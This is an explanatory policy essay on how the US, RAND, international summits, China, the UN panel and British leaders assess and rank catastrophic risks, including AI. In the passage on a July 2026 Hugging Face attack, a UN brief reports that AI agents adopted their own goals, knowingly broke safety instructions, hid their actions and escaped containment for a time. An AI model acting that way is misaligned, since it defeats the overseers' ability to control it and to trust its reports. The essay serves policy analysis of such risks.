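In December 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment that covers the next 30 years and explicitly includes human extinction, whereas the British register covers no more than five years. The order was in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a short part of that year's defence bill.

### What the Act requires

The Act, now part of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risks as events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. It uses the narrower term "existential risk" only for outcomes that would result in human extinction. A permanent world dictatorship, which is existential by Nick Bostrom's definition, could count only as a global catastrophic risk under the Act.

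The Act gives six examples of such threats: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "emerging technologies". It does not name AI. The officials and researchers who carried out the assessment took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology. They covered synthetic biology under pandemics and included AI in the final list.

Congress assigned the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must consult senior officials from across the government, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and NASA. An earlier version of the bill would have made the President responsible, with help from a committee led jointly by a White House representative and a FEMA official. The final Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports,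 so the Secretary cannot use it to make another department change its spending.

The first report was due within a year and the next ones every ten years after that. Each must include:

- expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years
- separate estimates of each major threat's likelihood and consequences, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly within ten years
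- recommendations for new laws, where appropriate

The Act also requires officials to add an annex to the government's main emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, they must assume that power, transport, communications, health care and water may have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces cannot help much. FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year after the annex is added, and Congress must receive a report within a year of the exercise.

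These plans are meant to help survivors. They could save many lives after a nuclear war or a pandemic, but they do little to prevent one and would not help in a disaster that kills everyone.

### How RAND compared six hazards

The Department of Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for it. The report appeared in late October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on each hazard, and two team members were responsible for AI.

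They asked the same questions about every hazard: what causes it, what harm it could do, how the risk might change, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. They considered four kinds of harm:

- deaths
- damage to ecosystems
- instability in economies and governments
- loss of human capabilities, such as health and control over one's surroundings

The assessment argued that counting only deaths would define catastrophe too narrowly, because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still bring civil society to a halt. By this standard, AI could cause a catastrophe by taking decisions out of human hands, even if nobody died.

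These were the main findings on likelihood and on how each risk would change over the next decade:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, by an uncertain amount |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Constant or decreasing |
| Climate change | Under 1% chance of more than 4°C of warming | Increasing |
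| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No single figure; natural pandemics becoming more frequent | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Constant |

Willis and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the risk from AI is growing. They list it as increasing in a summary table, but they also write that the uncertainties make it difficult to determine the change with any confidence. Readers could therefore cite the assessment to support or dispute the claim that the government considers AI a growing danger.

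### What RAND concluded about AI

Willis and colleagues treat AI as different in kind from the other hazards because it has no physical force of its own. They compare it to petrol on a fire. People could deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe, or it could push important systems towards results that nobody wanted.

According to the assessment, the least likely path from AI to nuclear war is a badly designed system launching weapons by itself. A likelier path is that an AI system wrongly reports an incoming attack and a human leader retaliates. On pandemics, the assessment describes researchers who changed the goal of a drug-discovery system so that it rewarded toxicity, and obtained designs for new chemical weapons. The same approach might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but turning a design into a weapon takes equipment and skills that the software does not supply.

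They were more dismissive of an AI takeover. They found "no compelling evidence" that one could happen within 30 years, and called its likelihood over a century unknowable. They also saw inadequate evidence that AI would turn other dangers into global catastrophes within 30 years.

These are judgements about evidence, and Willis and colleagues warn elsewhere that low confidence does not mean low probability. But an official who has to put a number in a budget could easily read "no compelling evidence" as a probability of zero. Willis and colleagues also cite surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at between 2% and 5%, but they use them to show what researchers believe, not to estimate the risk.

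Since 2024, new evidence has emerged on whether people can contain capable AI systems, a question on which RAND had little evidence. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and Astra's test results both bear on this question, though they are far from a takeover. The next assessment is not due under the Act until December 2033.

To make an AI catastrophe less likely, RAND suggests safer design, human oversight of important decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development. But under response and recovery, it marks AI as "not applicable" because the ways a catastrophe might unfold are too uncertain. AI is the only one of the six hazards with that entry. The Act's annex is meant for response, so the required plans fit AI worst, and AI is also the hazard whose likelihood is least certain. FEMA could still prepare for particular cases, such as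 an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off power to several states.

### Why there is no single ranking

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not comparing the hazards by probability. The first is that the evidence is too thin for several of them, and they doubted that careful interviews with experts would produce trustworthy figures for a risk as new as AI. The second is that the hazards arise in very different ways, from an asteroid whose orbit astronomers can calculate to a leader's decision to start a nuclear war, which nobody can calculate. They wrote that a single number for each hazard "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

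RAND also had an ethical reason for caution. Ranking risks by expected harm appeals to people who want to do the most good in total, including for future generations. Others think a government owes more to people who are already suffering, or to its own citizens. RAND wanted a method that people with any of these views could accept.

The Act let RAND leave out figures for individual threats where they were not feasible or credible. It also required an estimate of the combined risk, with no such exception, but Willis and colleagues did not supply that estimate.

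RAND sorted the hazards by how widely the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. Small asteroids and stronger hurricanes cause regional damage that scientists understand well, so existing emergency plans suit them. Large asteroids and natural pandemics need international cooperation. RAND places AI systems with human-level abilities and harmful goals among the global, poorly understood hazards, for which it recommends doing research and testing plans against many hypothetical scenarios.

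This arrangement has some of the effects of a ranking. Willis and colleagues advise governments to develop plans when adequate evidence supports an assessment. A department that followed this advice literally would finish its hurricane plans and wait for better research on AI, regardless of which risk was larger. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, suggests a question that shows the weakness of waiting: will the evidence arrive before the chance to act has passed?

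Readers can also draw their own ranking from the assessment. Pielke (2024) put his reading of it into a table in *Global Existential Risks*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He stressed that RAND had not identified climate change as an existential risk, and argued that concern about the climate should not overshadow the risks that are existential. His evidence was that no published study describes a single climate disaster that kills a quarter of the population. But RAND found no compelling evidence for an AI takeover within 30 years either. Missing evidence counts for more with climate change, which scientists have studied and modelled for decades, than with AI systems that nobody has built yet.

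### What the government did with the assessment

The Department of Homeland Security published RAND's work, but its effect on planning is harder to see. In January 2026, more than three years after the Act, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) concluded that the government had yet to develop robust contingency plans for systemic risks from future AI. The report summarises a meeting of about 80 officials and specialists at the US Capitol.

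National exercises still follow other priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) describes the large drills that FEMA runs every two years. The 2022 exercise simulated an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, and the 2024 exercise a hurricane in Hawaii. The current one, which began in April 2026, simulates cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure and are carried out with the help of a terrorist organisation. This comes close to the Act's assumption that several essential services have failed, and AI could make such an attack easier. But the report's history of the laws and orders behind the exercises does not include the Act, which suggests that none of these exercises was the test that Congress required.

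Priorities set by a National Security Council committee often guide the choice of subject for these exercises, which FEMA does not make directly. This gives the White House much of the influence over the exercises that the earlier bill would have given it over the assessment. The results of the exercises are not public.

FEMA's future has also been in question. President Trump set up a council to review the agency in January 2025, and around the same time he dismissed every member of the board Congress had created to advise FEMA. The council approved its final report on 7 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency whose future is uncertain is poorly placed to lead long-range planning for catastrophes that have never happened.

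### How an agency could turn the list into a budget

US agencies already have a way to decide whether a safety measure is worth its price. They estimate how many deaths it would prevent, multiply by the value of a statistical life, and compare the result with the cost:

benefit = reduction in risk × population × value of a statistical life

Economists estimate the last term from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher risk. It is not the price of any particular person's life. If people will typically pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of roughly that size.

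Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, it would save an expected 340,000 lives, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. The programme passes the test if it costs less than that.

An agency could apply the same calculation to each hazard on RAND's list, then fund the programmes with the most benefit per dollar until its money ran out. RAND supplies usable probabilities for only two of the hazards below. The other probabilities come from the 2022 forecasting tournament, with the forecasts for 2100 spread evenly over the years. The shares of Americans killed by an eruption or a nuclear war are invented.

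| Hazard | Chance over 30 years | Share of Americans killed | Value of removing the whole risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | 0.0003% | All | $10 billion |
| Supervolcano eruption | 0.2% | 1% | $68 billion |
| Nuclear catastrophe (superforecasters) | 1.5% | Half | $26 trillion |
| AI extinction (superforecasters) | 0.15% | All | $5 trillion |
| AI extinction (domain experts) | 1.15% | All | $39 trillion |

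By the tournament's figures, AI warrants hundreds of times as much attention as asteroids, even on the superforecasters' low estimate. Whether it ranks above nuclear war depends on which group the agency believes. The ranking also depends on the test counting only American lives here, because a nuclear war would probably kill a larger share of people in the United States than in most countries.

The last column gives the value of removing each risk completely, but no programme would achieve that. No known method can prevent a supervolcano eruption, although evacuation plans could still save lives. The agency can pay for telescopes and deflection tests for asteroids, but for AI it would have to guess how much of the risk a given sum would remove.

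### How much the test would justify spending on AI

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied this reasoning in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They proposed measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and expected them together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. By the calculation above, the benefit would be more than eight times the cost if the disasters prevented would have killed everyone, and more than four times the cost if they would have killed half of all Americans.

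Shulman and Thornley's main point was that this argument works without counting future generations. They thought a government that counted every possible future life would have to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, citizens would pay only what their own safety is worth to them. They argued that this would still reduce existential risk by almost as much as counting every future life.

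The weak point is the claim that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make it plausible, they asked readers to imagine a huge number of worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and to consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to think about but adds no evidence about whether the measures work.

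The economist Charles Jones looked at AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He estimated that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to deal with Covid-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

He then uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, spreading that sum over the period gives about 5% of output a year.

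Jones then built a model in which people give up some consumption now to lower the chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone. The best amount to spend depends mainly on the size of the risk, how much people value their remaining years compared with extra consumption, and how much the spending reduces the risk. For most of the combinations of values he tried, spending at least 1% of output a year was worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations.

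The US economy is about $30 trillion a year, so 1% is $300 billion and 5% is $1.5 trillion. The lower figure is about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. But if money cannot reduce the risk at all, the right amount to spend is zero.

The comparison with Covid makes the case look stronger than it is. In 2020 governments knew that people who stay apart infect each other less, so they had good reason to expect that their sacrifices would save lives. There is no equally well-tested way to prevent extinction from AI.

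The value of a statistical life is also less reliable for large risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death probably cannot pay $1 million to avoid a 1-in-10 chance. Scaling up from small risks therefore overstates what people would pay to avoid large ones. Jones's model avoids the worst of this problem because it includes the consumption people lose as they spend more on reducing the risk.

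### Why large catastrophes need a joint test

The table above treats each hazard separately, which can give the wrong answer when the sums are large. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that preventing all of the catastrophes may be a mistake even if preventing each one on its own is worth more than it costs.

In their model, catastrophes permanently reduce consumption, and society can remove each type of catastrophe by giving up a fixed share of its consumption forever. Paying to remove one leaves people poorer, so the next payment hurts more. The benefit of removing several catastrophes also differs from the sum of the benefits of removing each one alone. For example, a society willing to give up half its consumption to remove either of two catastrophes will not give up everything to remove both.

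The rule is simple under one common assumption, that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a person whose income has halved. For each catastrophe, *w* is the largest share of consumption society would give up to remove it alone, and *t* is the share that removing it actually costs. Society should choose the group of catastrophes with the highest score:

score = (1 + the sum of *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)) × the product of (1 − *t*)

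Doing nothing scores 1. In an invented case with two equal dangers, society would give up 50% of its consumption to remove either one, and removing each costs 45%:

| Choice | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 1.00 |
| Prevent one | (1 + 1) × 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Prevent both | (1 + 1 + 1) × 0.55 × 0.55 | 0.91 |

Each project is worth carrying out on its own, but carrying out both is worse than doing nothing. Together they would take about 70% of consumption, and society would give up at most 67% to eliminate both dangers.

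The problem can also arise with less extreme figures. If preventing each of six hazards cost 5% of consumption and, taken alone, justified paying 6%, only four would be worth preventing under the formula. Six agencies that each assessed only their own hazard would all approve their programmes and together spend too much. Jones's 5% for AI is large enough for this to matter if pandemics and nuclear war deserve similar sums. For programmes that cost a small fraction of 1% and bring similarly small benefits, separate tests give nearly the same answer as a joint one.

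The value of removing one extinction risk depends on how many others remain, because someone saved from an AI disaster may still die in a nuclear war. David Thorstad made the same point about dangers in future centuries.

The Act requires an estimate of the combined risk, but not of the cost of reducing all the major threats together. The Secretary also has no power to move money between departments.

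### When the probability and the reduction are both guesses

Critics can accept every formula above and still reject the results, because the two most important inputs for AI are guesses. The first is the probability, which RAND would not estimate. The second is the share of the risk that a programme would remove. Estimates of that are even weaker, because nobody can observe whether a programme prevented an extinction.

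Errors in the two guesses multiply. If the risk is between 0.38% and 3%, the tournament's two estimates, and a programme might remove between 0.1% and 10% of it, the programme could be worth as little as $13 billion to Americans or as much as $10 trillion. A $100 billion programme would therefore return between about 13 cents and $100 for each dollar spent. Some programmes could increase the risk, for example if safety research also helped companies build more capable systems, and their benefit would then be negative.

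An agency can make the problem more manageable by working backwards. A $100 billion programme breaks even if it saves 10,000 expected lives, which means cutting the risk to each American by about 1 in 34,000. The share of the risk it must remove depends on the starting estimate:

| Estimate of AI extinction risk | Share a $100 billion programme must remove |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.8% |
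| Domain experts, 3% | 0.1% |
| Evan Hubinger, 10% | 0.03% |

Officials can then discuss whether a programme, such as independent testing of new models, would plausibly remove at least 0.8% of the risk. That is easier than estimating how large the risk is, and people who disagree about the probability might give the same answer.

A low threshold can also mislead, because almost any proposal seems able to remove 0.1% of a risk. An agency that approved every programme on that basis could not choose between them and would run into the problem that Martin and Pindyck described. The test gives good reason to spend more than the US government does now on reducing AI risk, particularly on research into which measures work. It is much weaker evidence for spending as much as 5% of the economy.

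### What sets American priorities in 2026

The Act produced no ranking, so other assessments and political decisions serve in its place. The March 2025 edition of the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment began with drug traffickers and other criminal and terrorist groups, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An assessment organised around foreign adversaries leaves little room for an accident at an American AI company, however serious.

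National security professionals put deliberate misuse first in a survey published on 2 September 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 72% of respondents placed misuse by adversaries, such as the creation of biological or cyber weapons, among their top three concerns. The respondents, who included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals, answered 70 questions on subjects including military AI, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

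A third of them also expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Forty per cent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. The survey defined a catastrophe as 10 million deaths or more. The forecasting tournament's threshold was 80 times higher, so the two sets of estimates are not comparable.

Sixty-one percent of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the level they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. Many people whose careers have centred on national security therefore doubt a common argument against regulation, that the United States must not slow down.

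Which risks concerned respondents most depended on the question. When asked about the use of AI with nuclear weapons, more than a third of respondents called the lack of international rules for military AI "extremely concerning", a rating that none of them gave to any other risk. 87% thought AI could work out sensitive information from open or commercially available sources, but only 6% put this among their top three threats.

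The survey is an imperfect guide to what officials think. The announcement does not give the total number of respondents, only how many completed the specialist sections: 42 on cybersecurity, 42 on nuclear weapons, and 25 on chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, supported the work. On the other hand, the survey closed before that summer's cyber incidents, and its lead author was sure they would have influenced the results.

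The White House has focused on how companies check themselves. On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary, with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the title does not mean that the Accord puts superhuman systems first.

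*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines don't rank the risks. What the auditors find will depend largely on the standards, because checking protection against theft will reveal different problems from checking whether a model obeys its operators.

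Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three main proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in when the government would step in, which affects the risks it would be most likely to catch:

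| Proposal | Main difference | Risk it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on what the regulator tests for |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a model's release | Misuse by the public or by foreign groups |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions | Loss of control, including during development |

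The last column is an inference from what each proposal would do. Requiring approval before release would not have stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models caused the damage during a test. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the danger, and liability for unintended actions would have given OpenAI a stronger financial reason to prevent it. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar gives the most priority to loss of control, since it would ban superintelligence.

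The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not begin until mid-2028.

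## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Even a strict American law would not cover a model trained in China, and most countries have no leading AI company to regulate. Since 2023, governments have tried to agree on common priorities at international summits, each of which ended with a declaration. Diplomats negotiate what each declaration names and leaves out, so the texts show which dangers governments were willing to put first in public. The declarations contain no probabilities or budgets.

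### What each declaration names

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union began with everyday uses of AI, such as housing, employment and justice. They called bias, privacy and similar issues "critically important". They then turned to the most capable general-purpose models, warning of possible misuse and "unintended issues of control". They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

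The Bletchley Declaration discusses present harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, before it turns to advanced models. The signatories mostly welcomed efforts under way elsewhere to address the present harms, but set a joint agenda of research, testing and national policies for advanced models. The declaration does not mention human extinction, although the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement five months earlier.

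South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and names no specific danger. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named specific dangers in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They wrote of "severe risks", rather than catastrophe, from models that help with chemical and biological weapons, and then from models that evade human oversight, for example through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation".

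The ministers also wanted to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds. Its title included the phrase "for People and the Planet", and its priorities included access to AI, market concentration, work and energy use. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not sign and that the summit had sidelined discussion of risks.

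A year later in New Delhi, the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted a declaration that does not contain the word "risk". Its section on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the full text.

| Declaration | Dangers named, in order | Catastrophe or loss of control | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bias, privacy and other everyday harms; deceptive content; misuse and control of advanced models | Both | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
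| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; models evading oversight | Loss of control; "severe" instead of "catastrophic" | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, 2025 | Unequal access; market concentration; effects on work; energy use; false information | Neither | Over 50 countries, including China, without the US and Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Security in general terms; energy demand | Neither | 87 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain, China and Russia |

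The New Delhi total comes from the declaration's attached list, which also includes a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a higher total, 91 countries and organisations.

### Why catastrophe dropped out

AI systems became far more capable between the first summit and the fourth, and nobody found a reliable way to control them, so the change cannot have been a response to reassuring evidence.

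The hosts' interests partly explain the summits' shift away from safety, since a government courting AI investors has little reason to fill its closing statement with warnings about their product. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister in 2023, wanted the country to lead on AI safety. Safety was already one aim among several before the Seoul summit, when Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, published a joint article promoting "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI. India wanted to act as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a commentary that welcomed the move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Nolan (2026),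 in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, described a "$200 billion boost" at the end of the summit.

Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States didn't sign the summit's statement. Britain also refused, but for a nearly opposite reason. Its officials complained that the statement was vague about global governance and dealt too little with national security. The two refusals therefore aren't evidence that the governments ranked the risks the same way.

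Other countries had different needs. Three African countries signed at Bletchley Park and twelve at New Delhi, which was the first of these summits in the Global South, according to Nolan. By one estimate in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A government in that position gains little from debating thresholds for models it cannot inspect. Cheaper access to AI would benefit it within a few years, and it may see being left behind as the more likely danger.

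Every signatory has to accept a declaration's text, so one determined government can often remove a phrase. By contrast, one enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process. A danger may be missing from a declaration because a single powerful country objected, even if most of the others considered it urgent. Adding signatories makes such an omission more likely, but a small group can also be vague. The ten national leaders in Seoul named fewer dangers than the 27 ministers did a day later.

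### China's own list

A government's signature on a summit text can reveal little about its views on AI risk. China signed the Paris and New Delhi texts, which left out loss of control, but its own guidance covers the subject. In September 2025, between those two summits, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, with guidance from the country's internet regulator. The framework divides risks into those built into the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. Preventing loss of control is one of its governing principles.

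The first version, a year earlier, had already warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0 also covers the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It therefore includes both dangers that ministers named in the Seoul statement, which China did not sign.

The framework covers loss of control alongside many other concerns, including prohibited content, job losses and disruption of the social order. It is guidance, not law, and does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. It is good evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, but it does not show how much they would give up to prevent it. For example, they might still reject a scheme that let foreigners inspect Chinese models.

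### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report that has continued after the summits' focus moved away from catastrophe. The British government announced a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, according to its statement to the UK Parliament. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition came out just before the Paris summit. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content.

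Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a representative. The panel gave "technical feedback only", as Bengio puts it, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. A government can therefore point out a mistake in the report, but it cannot remove an inconvenient finding, as it could when negotiating a declaration.

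The 2026 edition sorts risks by how they arise:

- **Malicious use:** fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

The report reviews the evidence on each group but does not rank the groups or the risks within them, leaving governments to decide which comes first. It gives loss of control its own section, whereas the 2026 expert panel had to fit it into other categories. But the groups do not indicate severity, since one contains both a chatbot's factual errors and a permanent loss of human control.

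Choosing what to include still sets priorities. The report covers general-purpose AI, which leaves out much of the damage from narrower systems, such as the Dutch tax authority's risk profiles. Bengio, who chaired the report, had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, and critics of that statement might reasonably ask whether a different chair would have given loss of control as much space. That question remains even though the large writing group and broad advisory panel make it harder for one person's view to dominate.

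### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The secretary-general put forward 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No country may have more than two members. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and 34 other countries have one. Members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio also chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

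The panel may be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that safeguards are failing but not which law to pass. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that this is difficult because governments want assessments that suit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Approval by the General Assembly gives the panel legitimacy in those countries that a report that began at a British summit may lack, but also gives governments more influence over who does the science.

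In its first report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, the panel chose to cover only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. The executive summary opens with AI's benefits and its growing abilities and use. Its section on risks starts with current harms, including sexual abuse images, mental health crises linked to chatbots, and the erosion of shared facts. The panel then warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage them may lead to "catastrophic outcomes". It gives no probabilities and does not weigh such outcomes against current harms. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may find it is too late to act by the time they have firm evidence.

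The panel's first short brief dealt with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio's explanation that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In July all three were present in a real system. The simpler lesson the panel drew was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

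The UN brief defines loss of control as a situation where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report limits the term to cases where nobody has a clear way to regain control. The July attack could count as loss of control under the UN definition, because OpenAI failed to contain its agents for a time. It would not count under the narrower definition, because people stopped them. Under a broader definition, loss of control is more likely and, on average, less severe. Two governments could therefore rank it quite differently on a risk register, even if the reports they cite have the same chair.

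The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

British leaders have since tried to put control back at the top of the international agenda. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. Burnham gave details on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK government, 2026), which proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

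1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's main worry was recursive self-improvement with little or no human involvement. The government's AI Security Institute had written to him the day before. Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces Burnham's evidence to a parliamentary committee, including passages from the letter. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits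 Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The compact puts human control first and misuse last. In September, Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had put cyberattacks first and models that exceed their instructions third. New evidence may explain some of the difference, since Burnham said that the prospect of self-improving AI had come much closer in recent months. But the strongest figures he gave the committee were about misuse. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government's latest budget also puts £500 million into a package that includes cyber defences and protection for schools and hospitals as well as tests of advanced AI. Cyberattacks may therefore still come first in British spending, despite the compact's ranking.

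The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so a compact would need the consent of governments with very different views. Burnham called the proposals "global guardrails", using a word he credited to President Trump, which may help in Washington. Independent checks will probably be the hardest part to agree on. At the committee hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (UK government, 2026). If AI development is speeding up, as the institute thinks, a year is a long time to wait for a text that may be voluntary.

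Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had made that complaint about earlier summits. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, published after the Seoul summit, Robinson objected that the summit's commitments remained voluntary, called ungoverned AI an existential risk, and repeated a 2023 call for an international AI safety body. In September 2026, Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

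The 2023 extinction statement used the same comparison to show how seriously people should take AI. Robinson and Üzümcü see it as a reason to think governments can act. Parts of the Manchester proposal resemble parts of existing agreements. Countries must already report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization, and international inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons.

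The comparison is weaker on enforcement. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but no instrument measures how far a model will obey its operators, and a thief can copy a model without anything going missing. The computers needed to train the largest models are easier to find. If the UN panel's estimate is right, an agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, but most of the countries that signed in New Delhi would have no say in it.

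## The dispute over who is entitled to rank the risks

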